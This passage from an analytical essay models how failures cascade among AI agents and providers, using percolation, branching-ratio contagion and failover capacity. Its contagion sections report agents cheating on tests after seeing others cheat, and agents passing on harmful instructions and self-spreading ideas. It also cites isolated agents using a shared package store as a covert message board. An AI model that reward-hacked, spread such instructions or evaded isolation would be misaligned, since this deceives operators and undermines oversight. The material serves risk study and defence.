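In practice, some nodes can work without the other network. A server with an emergency generator keeps running when its power station fails. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore lets only a fraction q_A of A's nodes depend on B, and a fraction q_B of B's nodes depend on A.

The working part still jumps to zero when coupling is strong, but when coupling is weak it shrinks to zero gradually, as in a single network. Failures still pass back and forth in the weak case. Physicists call the jump a first-order transition and the gradual change a second-order one. In simulations with 2.5 links per node, the collapse was abrupt when the two fractions were 0.7 and 0.6, and gradual when they were 0.2 and 0.75. Parshani and colleagues also calculated the boundary between the two types of collapse. If all of B depends on A and the networks are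 equally dense, the collapse becomes abrupt once more than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B, provided the networks have enough links for an abrupt collapse to be possible.

The distinction is less clear for networks with hubs. According to *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012), the working part of such networks can first drop sharply and then decline smoothly to zero.

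### Many networks at once

Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2013) extended the theory in *Percolation of a general network of networks*. In their simplest case, each network depends on m others, a fraction q of nodes is involved in each dependence, and every network loses a fraction 1 − p of its nodes at the start. The working share of each network is then

P = (p/2^m)(1 − e^(−kP))[1 − q + √((1 − q)² + 4qP)]^m.

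If q is zero, this is the formula for a single network again. The total number of networks does not appear in it, so ten networks that each depend on two others fare no worse than five. What matters is m. For k = 4, the formula gives three regimes:

| Networks that each one depends on | Gradual collapse | Abrupt collapse | Collapse after a single failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q below 50% | q above 50% | never |
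| 2 | q below 38% | q from 38% to 72% | q above 72% |
| 3 | q below 31% | q from 31% to 42% | q above 42% |

These figures assume that dependencies come in mutual pairs, so if node a needs node b and b needs anything in a's network, then b needs a. Without this restriction, a may need b while b needs some other node in a's network, which needs another in b's, and one failure can spread along the whole chain. Gao and colleagues found that without it, two fully interdependent networks collapse when a single node fails, no matter how many links they have. The restriction is hard to justify for AI services, which rarely come in exclusive pairs.

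### Backup dependencies

Radicchi and Bianconi (2016) asked why so many real systems have several layers of dependence if every added layer makes a system more fragile. In *Redundant interdependencies boost the robustness of multiplex networks*, they suggested that added layers often serve as backups.

They compared two rules for a node that appears in M layers, such as an airport in the route maps of M airlines. Under the usual rule, the node works only if it belongs to the giant component in every layer. Under theirs, it works in one layer if it also works in at least one other. Before any initial damage, the working share is

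P = (1 − e^(−kP))^M if every layer is necessary, and

P = (1 − e^(−kP))(1 − e^(−(M−1)kP)) if one other layer is enough.

For two layers the rules are identical, and the networks hold together only if nodes have an average of at least 2.46 links per layer. With five layers, the requirement rises to 3.82 links under the first rule and falls to 1.46 under the second. Adding suppliers can therefore raise the threshold if a node needs all of them (AND), or lower it if the node can switch between them (OR).

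Radicchi and Bianconi illustrated this with the domestic routes that American, Delta and United flew among 183 US airports in January 2014. Adding the third airline enlarged the set of airports that at least two airlines connected. The set that all three connected was much smaller.

The result relies on the backup model's assumption that initial damage strikes each layer independently, which makes the common-cause share zero. The formula therefore overstates the protection for a company whose model providers rent the same data centre.

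Other versions are closer to how companies buy services. Gao and colleagues give an equation for nodes that have several supporters and fail only when they lose all of them. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (Di Muro, Valdez and colleagues, 2017) combines several supply links with thresholds for how much supply a node needs.

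### What the two networks would be for agents

When the two-network model is applied to agents, network A consists of the services they run on, such as models, clouds and tools, with links where one service calls another. Network B consists of the agents of many companies, with links where one agent sends work to another. Nearly every agent depends on some service, but failures can return to A only if some services also depend on agents. A cloud would depend on agents if its operator could repair faults only by using them. If those agents ran on a model hosted in the same cloud, a fault there could also disable the agents needed to repair it.

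Services probably depend on agents much less than agents depend on services. A model provider does not go down because an insurer's claims agent has stopped. If fewer than about a fifth of the services needed working agents, Parshani and colleagues' calculation implies that the system would break down gradually rather than abruptly. But that calculation keeps the model's other assumptions, two of which fit agents badly.

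The claims agent works if it can reach its model and its tools, even if it never exchanges a message with another agent. A percolation model would count it as failed in that case, because only nodes in B's giant component count as working. Without this rule, k no longer measures anything that keeps agents running, and 0.61 and the 21% border have no clear meaning for them. The rule makes more sense for the underlying internet connection, since an agent in a small fragment of the internet probably can't reach its suppliers.

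The other is the one-to-one partnership. If a thousand agents share five models equally, the failure of one model stops 200 agents at once. The percolation formulas describe a very large number of small, independent losses, for which the surviving fraction can take any value. Among five suppliers, it can only be 100%, 80%, 60% and so on. This is much closer to the common-shock model, with a few large shocks in place of one. (A variant called color-avoiding percolation does remove all nodes of one type together.)

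*SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, similarly concludes that older models of interdependence were not designed for links that run through shared AI models and software. It also describes the evidence on failures involving such links as sparse.

*Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* (Niu, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) offers a better starting point. Its model is a network of directed edges with no loops and no giant component. A node fails if it loses too many of its inputs. The threshold can range from the strictest rule, where a node needs all of its inputs (AND), to the most tolerant, where it needs only one (OR).

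They applied the strict rule to Bioconductor, a collection of 2,030 software packages for biology with 9,496 declared dependencies. Cutting a single dependency between two packages made 442 packages impossible to install or rebuild, including 342 (24%) of the 1,416 that the researchers had designated as end products. They assumed that nobody repairs or replaces anything. The loss is large because many packages are downstream of the cut, and it doesn't require failures to spread back upstream.

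Niu and colleagues also tested how much of a network an observer has to see. In 1,620 artificial networks, the observer had to trace back from only 7% of the end products, on average, to find 90% of the original sources, but from about 88% to get a stable ranking of the connections by how many source–product pairs ran through them. If AI supply chains behave the same way, a survey of a few hundred companies could identify most of the hidden suppliers but would not reliably show which of them matter most.

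Percolation can also be applied to agents in a way that avoids the giant-component problem. Nagaraj and Lee derive a percolation threshold for faults that pass directly from one agent to another. An edge in their model is a route for damage, so a giant component is harmful because it allows one fault to reach a large share of the agents.

### When coupling does not sharpen the collapse

Even in the physicists' own model, whether the collapse is sudden depends on the shape of the networks. Son and colleagues confirmed the sudden collapse for random networks, then tried lattices, grids in which each node links only to its nearest neighbours. They built two lattices on the same set of nodes and deleted different links at random from each. The working part shrank continuously to zero as nodes disappeared.

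The working part of the coupled lattices also shrank less steeply than that of a single lattice. Just above the threshold p_c, its size is proportional to (p − p_c) raised to some power. A smaller power means a steeper fall, and a power of zero means a true jump. Son and colleagues measured a power of 0.172 for coupled two-dimensional lattices and 0.139 for a single one. In three dimensions, the powers were 0.51 for coupled lattices and 0.417 for a single one. They noted that roads and telephone lines are tied to geography, so real infrastructure may resemble lattices more than random networks.

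Two papers reached a different conclusion by changing which nodes depend on each other. In Son and colleagues' lattices, each node and its partner occupied the same position in their respective networks. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) instead paired nodes at random across the whole lattice. The collapse was then abrupt however weak the coupling, and full coupling raised the critical surviving fraction from 0.593 to 0.826. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks* (2012) studied the cases between these two by varying the distance between partners.

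*Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) explains how the collapse of two networks depends on the distance between partners, the nodes that depend on each other across the networks. If partners are close together, a failure returns to roughly where it started, so damage stays local and the collapse is gradual. Above a critical distance, the collapse is abrupt. At intermediate distances, a hole left by failed nodes anywhere in the network can spread until it destroys both networks if it is large enough, and the size required does not increase with the size of the networks.

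AI services are closer to the long-distance case. A hospital in one country can rent a model that runs in another, and Google's faulty quota policy spread worldwide in seconds. But long-distance dependence alone is not enough to cause an abrupt collapse, because failures must also be able to spread back to the network they came from.

### Do connection maps predict real failures?

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested some topological models, which use only the pattern of connections, against a model of how electricity flows. They simulated failures in a standard test network and in 40 areas of the eastern US grid with 29,261 nodes in total. For each failure, they calculated the size of the resulting blackout and two topological measures: the average distance between nodes, and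 connectivity loss, which is the share of generators that an average node can no longer reach.

Connectivity loss and blackout size had a correlation of only 0.48 across all the simulations, and 0.21 for random failures. Many failures that cut off less than 10% of the connections to generators still caused very large blackouts. This happens because when a line fails, its current moves to every parallel path and may overload a line far away.

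Which nodes most needed protection also depended on the measure. The worst attack by distance targeted nodes that lie on many shortest paths. The worst by connectivity loss targeted the nodes with the most links, and the worst by blackout size targeted those that carried the most power. Removing ten of those high-power nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes. These results show that a map of connections can be a poor guide to damage when rerouted flow causes the damage. They do not refute the two-network model, which Hines and colleagues did not test.

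Korkali and colleagues did test the two-network model. They took a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, and gave it a communication network with nearly the same layout. They then varied the fraction of grid nodes that were coupled to it. In the percolation model, more coupling always made the system less robust. They compared this with three models that calculate power flows and let a control centre use the communication network to relieve overloaded lines:

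| Model | What happens when power or communication fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication keeps running through power failures | More robust |
| Intermediate | A communication node may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | More robust |
| Vulnerable | As in the intermediate model, but generators and customers also disconnect when their communication node fails | Less robust |

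Coupling helped in the first two models because the control centre could reduce demand and generation before overloads spread. The percolation model leaves out this benefit, so coupling can only do harm in it. Korkali and colleagues consider the vulnerable model unrealistic for grids, where most control equipment has batteries and a substation that loses contact keeps carrying power. They also interpret the Italian blackout differently. Communication failures reportedly slowed the restoration of power, prolonging the blackout but not necessarily extending it to more of the country.

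The vulnerable model is more realistic for agents, because an agent can do nothing without its AI model, whereas a substation still does its main job without instructions. A company with a tested backup is closer to the intermediate case. The argument about benefits does apply to agents, because some shared services exist to limit failures. A gateway that many companies use is a common point of failure, but it can also detect a faulty provider and move requests away from it. A cascade model that includes only the risk of a common failure will always make fewer connections look safer.

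The physicists have partly conceded these criticisms. Valdez and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the two-network model, write that such models show which mechanisms are possible but do not precisely predict how a particular system will behave. In their view, a model with all the engineering details would have so many parameters that nobody could see which mechanism was at work. This is a fair defence of the models as physics, but it means a company or regulator cannot take a threshold from them.

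The mechanism has some experimental support. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could prove the theory on real infrastructure, because researchers cannot control it. They describe a laboratory experiment with two superconducting networks, separated by a layer that blocks electric current but conducts heat. Each network lost its superconductivity gradually when warmed alone. When the researchers stacked the two, heat from failing parts of one network caused failures in the other, and both lost superconductivity abruptly at the same temperature. This happened because each network heated the other, but most of today's agents have no comparable effect on the services they depend on.

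## Faults that pass from one agent to the next

Faults can spread between agents because agents constantly read what other agents have written, though they rarely bring down the services they run on. A claims agent that misreads a policy clause can send its misinterpretation to a payments agent in a message, or save it in a shared document where other agents find it a week later. It can also change a tool that other agents use, such as shared code or a search index.

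Fixing a fault at its source helps to distinguish contagion from a common cause. If a thousand agents misread dates because of a faulty model update, they stop when the provider withdraws the update. If they instead copied the error from each other into their own files, most of them keep misreading dates after someone fixes the first agent.

### When one fault becomes many

The basic calculation is the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Suppose each agent has c contacts on average, and a faulty agent passes its fault to any given contact with probability q. (In the percolation formulas, q was the share of nodes that depend on another network.) The branching ratio R is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes:

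R = cq.

The first faulty agent causes R further failures on average, those cause R², and so on. If R is below 1, the total is finite even in an unlimited population:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last until the fault runs short of agents it has not reached. Let S be the share of agents it reaches in the end. In a large random network, S follows the giant-component equation for a single network, with R in place of the number of links and no nodes removed at the start:

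S = 1 − e^(−RS).

For agents with eight contacts each, the two formulas give:

| Transmission probability q | R | Size of outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 5 agents on average |
| 0.12 | 0.96 | 25 agents on average |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | up to 31% of all agents |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | up to 64% of all agents |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | up to 80% of all agents |

Individual outbreaks vary widely around these figures. At R = 0.8, about 45% of faults never leave the first agent, while a few reach dozens of agents. At R = 1.6, a fault that starts at one random agent has a 64% chance of causing a large outbreak and otherwise dies out after a few steps. Nagaraj and Lee, who write β for R, prove the change at R = 1 as part of Theorem 2.7. The result holds for any agents that fit the assumptions, but they did not measure c or q.

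*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits the branching ratio into five factors that an operator could influence separately: how often a compromised agent contacts others, how long it stays active, and the probabilities that the harmful content arrives, works on the recipient and persists there. For example, revoking a compromised agent's credentials shortens the time it is active, and starting every session from a fixed clean state makes persistence less likely. If there are several kinds of agent, each pair of kinds has its own ratio, and R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of those ratios.

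The paper also warns that the assumption of independence fails for real groups of agents, because they share backends and credentials. This can make an average R very misleading. Suppose all the agents with eight contacts run on the same model, and each misleading document fools either all of them or none. If one document in ten fools them, q is still 0.1 on average and R is still 0.8. But nine documents in ten do not spread at all, and the tenth has an R of 8 and reaches practically everyone. The forecast of about five agents is wrong in both cases, because the shared model adds a common shock to a calculation meant to cover only contagion.

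### Splitting agents into segments

Theorem 2.7 also covers the simplest structural defence, dividing the agents into m equal segments with no contact between them. An outbreak that starts at one agent can then reach at most S/m of the population. At R = 2, four segments reduce the largest outbreak from 80% of agents to 20%, and sixteen reduce it to 5%.

This formula assumes that agents have as many contacts within their segment as they previously had overall. If the operator cuts the links between segments without replacing them, agents have fewer contacts and R also falls. Cutting a random network into two equal halves would lower R from 1.6 to 0.8, so a large outbreak could no longer happen. However, the agents could no longer do whatever they used those links for.

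The cap of S/m applies only to a fault that starts in one place. Nagaraj and Lee note that an attacker who starts an outbreak in every segment can reach as large a share of agents as if there were no segments. A faulty model update could have the same effect without an attacker.

They also give an equation for outbreaks with many starting points. If a fraction g of agents is affected at the start, the fraction x affected in the end satisfies

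x = 1 − (1 − g)e^(−Rx).

Strictly, their version models the spread of exposure to a harmful instruction, which an exposed agent may or may not act on. With g = 1%, the final share is about 4.5% at R = 0.8 and 65% at R = 1.6. Contagion can therefore multiply the damage from a common cause several times even when R is below 1. When R is above 1 and the population is large, a fault with many starting points is almost certain to spread widely.

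### Two channels that add up

A compromise can pass between agents through a technical channel, such as a stolen password or a flaw in a shared tool. It can also pass by persuasion, when a compromised agent makes a request look authorised and a second agent carries it out using its own legitimate permissions. Security teams that look for break-ins may find nothing wrong with the second agent.

Suppose each agent can address c′ others, and each of them accepts a harmful request with probability p. In Theorem 2.21, Nagaraj and Lee prove that the two channels add:

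R = cq + c′p.

In one example, the technical channel contributes 0.8 to the reproduction number R, and the persuasive channel contributes 0.4. An outbreak through either channel alone would die out, but together they give R = 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. If persuasion also contributes 0.8, R rises to 1.6 and an outbreak can reach 64%. Both percentages are illustrations, not measurements.

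The theorem also implies that dividing a network into technical segments does not stop persuasion from spreading between them if every agent can still message every other. When c′p alone is above 1, an outbreak that takes off reaches at least the share S calculated from c′p, however many technical segments there are.

Adding the two contributions is correct only if a persuaded agent spreads the fault through both channels. If it can pass on only the persuasive request, an outbreak requires one contribution to exceed 1 by itself, so contributions of 0.8 and 0.4 would not cause one. Nagaraj and Lee expect the sum to be more accurate where agents share a workspace, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents will read. They recommend the sum for audits because it gives an earlier warning.

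Dividing networks and managing passwords do little to lower p. Nagaraj and Lee suggest labelling each instruction with its source, so that an agent can tell its owner's orders from another agent's text, and never giving another agent's requests the owner's authority. They cite an experiment with simulated traders as a sign that p may not be small. When the researchers marked good news in red and bad news in green, about a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors. This shows that presentation can mislead an agent, but none of those agents was trying to persuade another.

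### Coding agents that edit the same files

Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, applies the branching calculation to software that many coding agents edit at once. In this model, individual changes can become faulty, where a change is a set of edits that an agent proposes to a shared code repository. Two changes are in contention if they are open at the same time and modify at least one file in common.

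Russo explains the mechanism with a hypothetical episode in a billing program, where a billing period should include both its first and last day:

1. One agent rewrites the function that decides whether a day falls in the period and accidentally leaves out the last day. Its tests only check dates in the middle of the month, so the change passes review.
2. A second agent is already working on the same file. It adds a function for the length of the period, with a test that compares the length with the number of days the first function counts.
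3. The second agent updates its copy of the code, and its test now fails. It makes the test pass by leaving out the last day as well.
4. The second change passes review. The program now reports that March has 30 days, and would still do so if someone undid the first change.

A third agent that calculates charges from this length could inherit the error. If the second agent had seen its test fail but left its own code unchanged, correcting the first function would have fixed everything, as correcting any common cause does.

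In this model, q is the probability that a fault crosses from one change to another that is in contention with it. It is the product of three probabilities: that the second change takes in the faulty code (exposure), that it builds the fault into its own content (incorporation), and that tests and review miss the fault. If these were 50%, 20% and 50%, q would be 5%. Exposure rises when agents update their copies more often. Incorporation rises when agents make a failing test pass by matching whatever the code does. Better review lowers the chance that the fault is missed.

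Russo also replaces the average number of contacts, c, with a quantity that allows for uneven connections. A fault that spreads along links tends to arrive at well-connected changes, just as a person's friends have more friends than the person does, on average. If k is the number of changes that a given change is in contention with, and angle brackets denote averages, the number of onward links from a change that the fault has just reached is on average

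κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩.

The branching ratio is then R = qκ, and the threshold for q is 1/κ. In the random network that Nagaraj and Lee assume, κ equals c. In other networks, κ can differ greatly from c. If changes form a ring, where each shares a file with two others, κ is 1 and a fault can never keep spreading. If one large change shares files with nine small ones that share none with each other, the average number of links is slightly lower, at 1.8, but κ is 4. A large random network with this mix of links has a threshold of 25%.

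Russo calculated thresholds from 33,105 changes that coding agents submitted to 2,731 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. On average, a change was in contention with 2.6 others, but a change reached by following a random link between contending changes had about 108 other links. Most repositories had too little contention to have a threshold. Among the 472 that had one, the median was 56%, which a fault is unlikely to exceed. But the 13 repositories with thresholds below 5% contained 42.5% of all the changes. One company's coding agent wrote nearly all the changes in those 13 repositories.

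Whether faults spread in these repositories depends on q, which is still unknown. Russo tried to measure it by placing faults in 20 recorded pairs of changes and replaying them, but got no valid trials, partly because a recorded change cannot react to a new fault. The thresholds are also weak because they are based on links accumulated over seven months. One change had 731 links, although no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once. The calculation also ignores the order of events, so it includes routes that would require a fault to move backward in time. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 0.35%, almost all contention was over documentation and files that configure automated tests, which may seldom transmit faults. However, when only code files are counted, ten repositories, with 41.2% of the changes, still have thresholds below 5%.

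Even a good measurement of q might become outdated because agents adapt. Even without retraining, an agent can respond differently to the same contact depending on the messages, test results and earlier actions it has seen. In the billing episode, the second agent introduced its error only because a test had failed. Agents can also create new contacts. Russo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other used a shared store of software packages as a message board. Both the number of contacts and the chance of transmission can therefore change as a fault spreads. Overloaded human reviewers could also affect the spread, since they miss more faults when many changes arrive at once.

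### What experiments have measured

The simplest experiment tests whether more contacts mean more transmission. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 and made one of them assert a false answer to a fictional two-choice question. They used 36 questions and three networks:

| Contacts per agent | Contacts that adopted the false answer, on average | Share of contacts that adopted it |
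|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | one third |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third |
| 5 | 1.667 | one third |

The results match R = cq exactly, but the design guaranteed this if the model followed its instructions. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and two of the six private sources were rated below the false report's 80%. The model followed the source with the higher rating in every decision, so a third of the agents switched to the false report. The experiment shows that adding contacts adds opportunities for transmission, but it doesn't estimate how often agents believe each other's mistakes.

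It also shows why R can mislead in a small group. When each agent had five contacts, R was well above 1, yet only a third of the other agents adopted the false answer in the 12 questions that ran to the end. Every agent had already seen it in the first round, so there were no new agents to expose.

Niu and colleagues prove that if every agent divides a fixed number of messages among its contacts, adding contacts makes each contact less likely to transmit the fault, and R stays the same. They also prove that if each new contact brings extra messages, R rises, but the agents can compare more answers. In one example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently, and take a majority vote with their contacts. They need 16 contacts each to be right 90% of the time. With the amount of communication assumed in the example, R is then above 1 if an exposed agent adopts a false claim more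 than 52% of the time. In that case, no network of this kind can both reach 90% accuracy and be safe from outbreaks. Agents that share a model would gain less from voting, because their errors are correlated.

Transmission was far stronger in an experiment with six common frameworks for building teams of agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even in some teams with a reviewer. In the two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, all the agents adopted the notice when the central agent received it, but when a worker received it, only 9.7% adopted it in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

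Xie and colleagues fitted a transmission probability to each type of network and got values from 0.37 to 0.92. Each value applies to one link in one round, but agents in a team exchange messages repeatedly, so these are not values of q in R = cq. At 0.37 per round, the chance of transmission over five rounds is 90%. In their model, an error grows at first if the transmission probability, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of links, exceeds the rate at which agents drop the error. The fitted drop rate was at most 2.5% per round, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves. However, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow, so an ordinary slip might spread less. Operators have a lot of control over transmission, since a filter that checked claims before passing them on prevented the final infection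 in at least 89% of runs.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the largest networks of live agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution could not pass, and instructions not to write code just to pass that test. In small teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

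Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent to cheat every time and 64 to be honest. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings, the share at that point was 12%.

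Some of that increase had causes other than contagion. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted, so 11% is about 21 agents, but only six agents could see the planted cheat in that round. Most of the first cheats must have started some other way. All the agents ran on the same model and faced the same impossible test, which is a common cause. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The small-team experiments are better evidence that agents copy each other, because the researcher controlled what each agent saw.

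How much cheating spread also depended heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem, only the planted agents in the networks cheated. In the team experiments, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in the networks, and from 17% to 58% for the related gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking of the models may not hold generally, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

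*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences between models in the spread of ideas that include a call to pass them on. An idea about the supremacy of AI spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in their instructions made agents almost immune. In chains of up to ten agents, some ideas kept spreading while their content changed. For example, a message about loyalty to American technology turned into notes on the type of computer the agents were running on. A fault can therefore have a high R and still do less harm with each step. The paper describes the risk as real but currently limited.

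### Beliefs that need a crowd

The reproduction number R describes faults that can spread through a single contact. Agents adopt some beliefs only after encountering them several times, and the spread of those beliefs depends more on how many agents hold them at the start than on R.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that try to agree on one of two words. The agents imitate the choices of four language models, all from 2024 or early 2025, and remember their last five interactions. After a population of 10,000 settled on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always used the other. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of agents they had to replace to overturn the agreement was 3% if they replaced hubs, 16% if they chose agents at random, and 35%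 if they chose agents with few contacts.

These shares cannot be used in place of q. If the tipping point is 16%, a single stubborn agent changes nothing, however many contacts it has, whereas a fault with R above 1 can spread from one agent. Results also vary widely around the medians. In some cases involving Llama, 32 or fewer stubborn agents out of 10,000 were enough, and in seven cases the agreement held until every agent had been replaced. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that the game is a simplified task and that results depend on the model. Still, in every case they could compare, hubs were at least as easy to exploit as random agents, which agrees with what Xie and colleagues found for central agents.

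### From one system to many companies

Nearly all these experiments tested agents within a single system, where they work on a common task and have reason to trust each other. In each network that Niu, Passaro, Vaid and their colleagues studied, all the agents also ran on the same model. Agents at different companies may run on different models, have different instructions and treat outside messages with more suspicion, all of which could lower q. A person may also read a document before passing it on. But an agent can send the same faulty document to many customers, and nobody has an overview of who receives it.

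*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the closest test of spread between agents with separate owners. It simulated personal assistants with private memories that could affect each other only through documents their users exchanged. In the larger simulations, harmful instructions reached 60–80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight steps. This shows that harmful instructions can spread between agents that aren't directly connected. However, the researchers designed the instructions to spread and chose who exchanged documents with whom, so the results don't estimate how often this happens between real companies.

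Companies resemble the segments in Theorem 2.7, but they are not completely isolated. For a rough calculation, suppose each company runs 200 agents, R is 1.6 within a company, and one agent in ten has a contact at another company. An outbreak in one company reaches about 128 agents, which have about 13 outside contacts in total. Each outside agent that catches the fault has a 64% chance of starting an outbreak in its own company. An outbreak in one company therefore causes outbreaks in more than one other company, on average, if the fault has more than about a 12% chance of crossing each outside contact. If each company runs 2,000 agents, the threshold is about 1.2%. A test with a few dozen contacts between companies could easily miss a transmission probability that low.

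## Failures spread by shifted load

When a provider fails and its customers rush to a backup, whether the backup stays up depends mainly on its headroom (α), how many customers switch, and how often their software retries failed requests.

### Redistributing load across a network

The best-known model of overload cascades comes from physics. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load L is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

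C = (1 + α)L.

The cascade runs as follows:

1. Remove one node.
2. Find the shortest paths among the remaining nodes and recalculate every load.
3. Remove every node whose load now exceeds its capacity.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when no node is overloaded.

In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few hubs, removing a single high-load node disabled or cut off more than 60% of the others when each node could carry 20% more than its normal load (α = 0.2). Even when each node could carry twice its normal load (α = 1), the largest connected part shrank by more than 20%. Removing a random node rarely did much, because most nodes carry little traffic. In networks where every node had exactly three links, no cascade started even with α as low as 0.05. Motter and Lai also tested a map of the western US power grid, where removing one high-load node shrank the largest connected part by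 more than half, even with α = 1.

Later researchers removed many nodes at once. In *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018), the network keeps most of its nodes if the initial damage is below a threshold and disintegrates if the damage is above it. Valdez and colleagues add that this change is abrupt when α is small and gradual when it is large. They also point out that the order of failures affects the outcome in overload models, unlike in percolation. In power grid models, removing overloaded lines one at a time produces blackouts of all sizes, while removing them all together tends to produce either small blackouts or very large ones.

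AI providers do not relay traffic for each other, so they have no equivalent of shortest paths. A request that cannot reach Claude goes to the customer's backup, or fails if there is none. An overloaded provider can also refuse requests and recover later, whereas Motter and Lai's nodes fail permanently. The capacity rule still makes sense for providers, as does the finding that losing an unusually large node is far more dangerous than losing a typical one.

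### When a neighbour absorbs the overload

Moving load elsewhere can also stop a cascade. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this with a sandpile model, in which grains of load fall one at a time on random nodes. A node with k links topples when it holds k grains, and sends one grain along each link. A few grains vanish on the way, which stops the network from filling up.

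A grain arriving at a node with k links topples it about one time in k, and the node then sends out k grains. Each toppling therefore causes about one more on average. Because this branching ratio R is close to 1, most cascades are small but a few are enormous.

"Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks" simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, in which each node had three links within its own network and some nodes also had a link to the other. As the share of nodes with such a link rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the probability that a cascade overloaded more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the links carried load away and the other network usually absorbed it. Beyond that share, the probability rose again, because load came back more easily and cascades that began in the other network spilled over.

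The largest cascades across both networks combined grew as the number of links between the networks increased. This growth almost disappeared when the researchers redirected existing links instead of adding new ones. They concluded that the growth came mainly from the extra capacity, because each new link lets two nodes hold more load, and in this model more capacity means more load on average. The network with less capacity also needed fewer links to its neighbour to minimise its own large cascades. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the levels of interconnection that minimised their large cascades were about 5% and 30%, respectively.

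These results are about idealised power grids, but the point about capacity could also apply to AI providers. New servers add spare capacity only while they are idle. If a provider buys servers to absorb its rivals' outages and then fills them with new customers, α returns to its old value and more demand has to move to other providers when that provider fails.

### The failover condition

A simple condition shows when the surviving providers can cope. Let total demand equal 1, and suppose a provider with share s fails. A fraction f of its demand moves to the survivors, and customers' software sends each moved request r times on average. (This r is unrelated to the branching ratio R.) The survivors, whose normal load adds up to 1 − s, receive an extra r·f·s. If they receive it in proportion to their size and all have headroom α, they hold only if

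r·f·s/(1 − s) ≤ α.

This is Motter and Lai's capacity rule applied to a few providers. It is arithmetic, not a measurement of real AI services.

Suppose three providers have 45%, 35% and 20% of the market, and each has 25% headroom. All these numbers are invented. The condition gives the largest share of a failed provider's demand that can move without overloading the others:

| Provider that fails | Each request sent once (r = 1) | Each request sent three times (r = 3) |
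|---|---|---|
| 45% of the market | 31% | 10% |
| 35% of the market | 46% | 15% |
| 20% of the market | 100% | 33% |

With m equal providers, s/(1 − s) equals 1/(m − 1), so each provider needs headroom of at least 1/(m − 1) if all of a failed provider's demand moves and each request is sent once. That is 100% with two providers, 50% with three, 25% with five and 10% with eleven. A market with many equal providers can therefore survive a failure with much less idle capacity than a market with two or three.

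This advantage shrinks if providers fail together. When k of m equal providers stop at once, the survivors need headroom of k/(m − k), so with five providers, losing two instead of one raises the headroom needed from 25% to 67%. In the invented market, if a data centre failure stopped both the providers with 45% and 20% shares, the third could absorb only 13% of their demand.

The condition also assumes a favorable split of redirected requests. Suppose the largest provider fails and a quarter of its demand moves. If the other two share it in proportion to their size, their load rises by 20% and neither fails. But if most gateways list the smallest provider as the first backup, its load rises by 56% and it fails. If those requests then move to the last provider, along with a quarter of the smallest provider's own demand, the last provider's load rises by 46% and it fails too. Total headroom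 is the same in both cases, so common default settings in gateways could determine whether a cascade happens.

The value of r depends on how often requests to the survivors fail, because software repeats a request only after a failed attempt. In normal conditions, r is close to 1. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a Datadog survey in which 5% of calls to language models returned errors, which would make r about 1.05 if software repeated each failed call until it succeeded. In an overload, r can reach the maximum number of attempts the software allows. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Python library makes up to three attempts by default.

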